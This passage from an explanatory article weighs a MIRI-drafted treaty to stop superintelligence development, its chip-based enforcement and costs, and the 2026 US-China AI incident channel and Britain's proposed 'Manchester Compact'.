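MIRI's researchers reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. Even if they are right, a government could still abuse the new powers. Less intrusive methods might reduce that danger. Software could scan a company's code and report only suspected breaches, and whistleblower programmes require no general surveillance. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994 an international centre helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

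Rules might also hold back careful developers while everyone else continues. The draft treaty estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. The treaty would allow sales of chips and chip-making machines only to members, and would apply sanctions and, if necessary, force to outsiders too. The threat of losing access to chips should persuade many countries to join, but it would have less effect on a country or gang that already had enough chips.

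The treaty would also delay useful AI, give up America's lead and hurt the companies on which stock markets now depend. Its designers accept these losses because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would see the treaty as giving up a great deal to guard against a remote danger.

Daley describes a less demanding agreement, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs without capping them. Each side would get a warning and could keep developing AI. This might suit two rivals that both feared a surprise, but a country that expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to warn its rival.

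### What have governments agreed so far?

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in September 2026. According to China's account, Xi said the two countries could work together to prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

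An incident channel could help when evidence is ambiguous, because one government could quickly ask the other about a suspicious site. But the other would have no duty to answer truthfully or let anyone in. The two presidents also remained far apart on common rules, as the 19 November headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

Britain is trying to get more countries to agree on AI safety. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve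 the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Independent checks would improve on today's voluntary access for groups such as METR. But the outline contains no register of chips, no right to enter a suspicious site and no penalty for refusing, so it would do little about undeclared projects. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home. Even British companies may therefore wait some time for binding rules.
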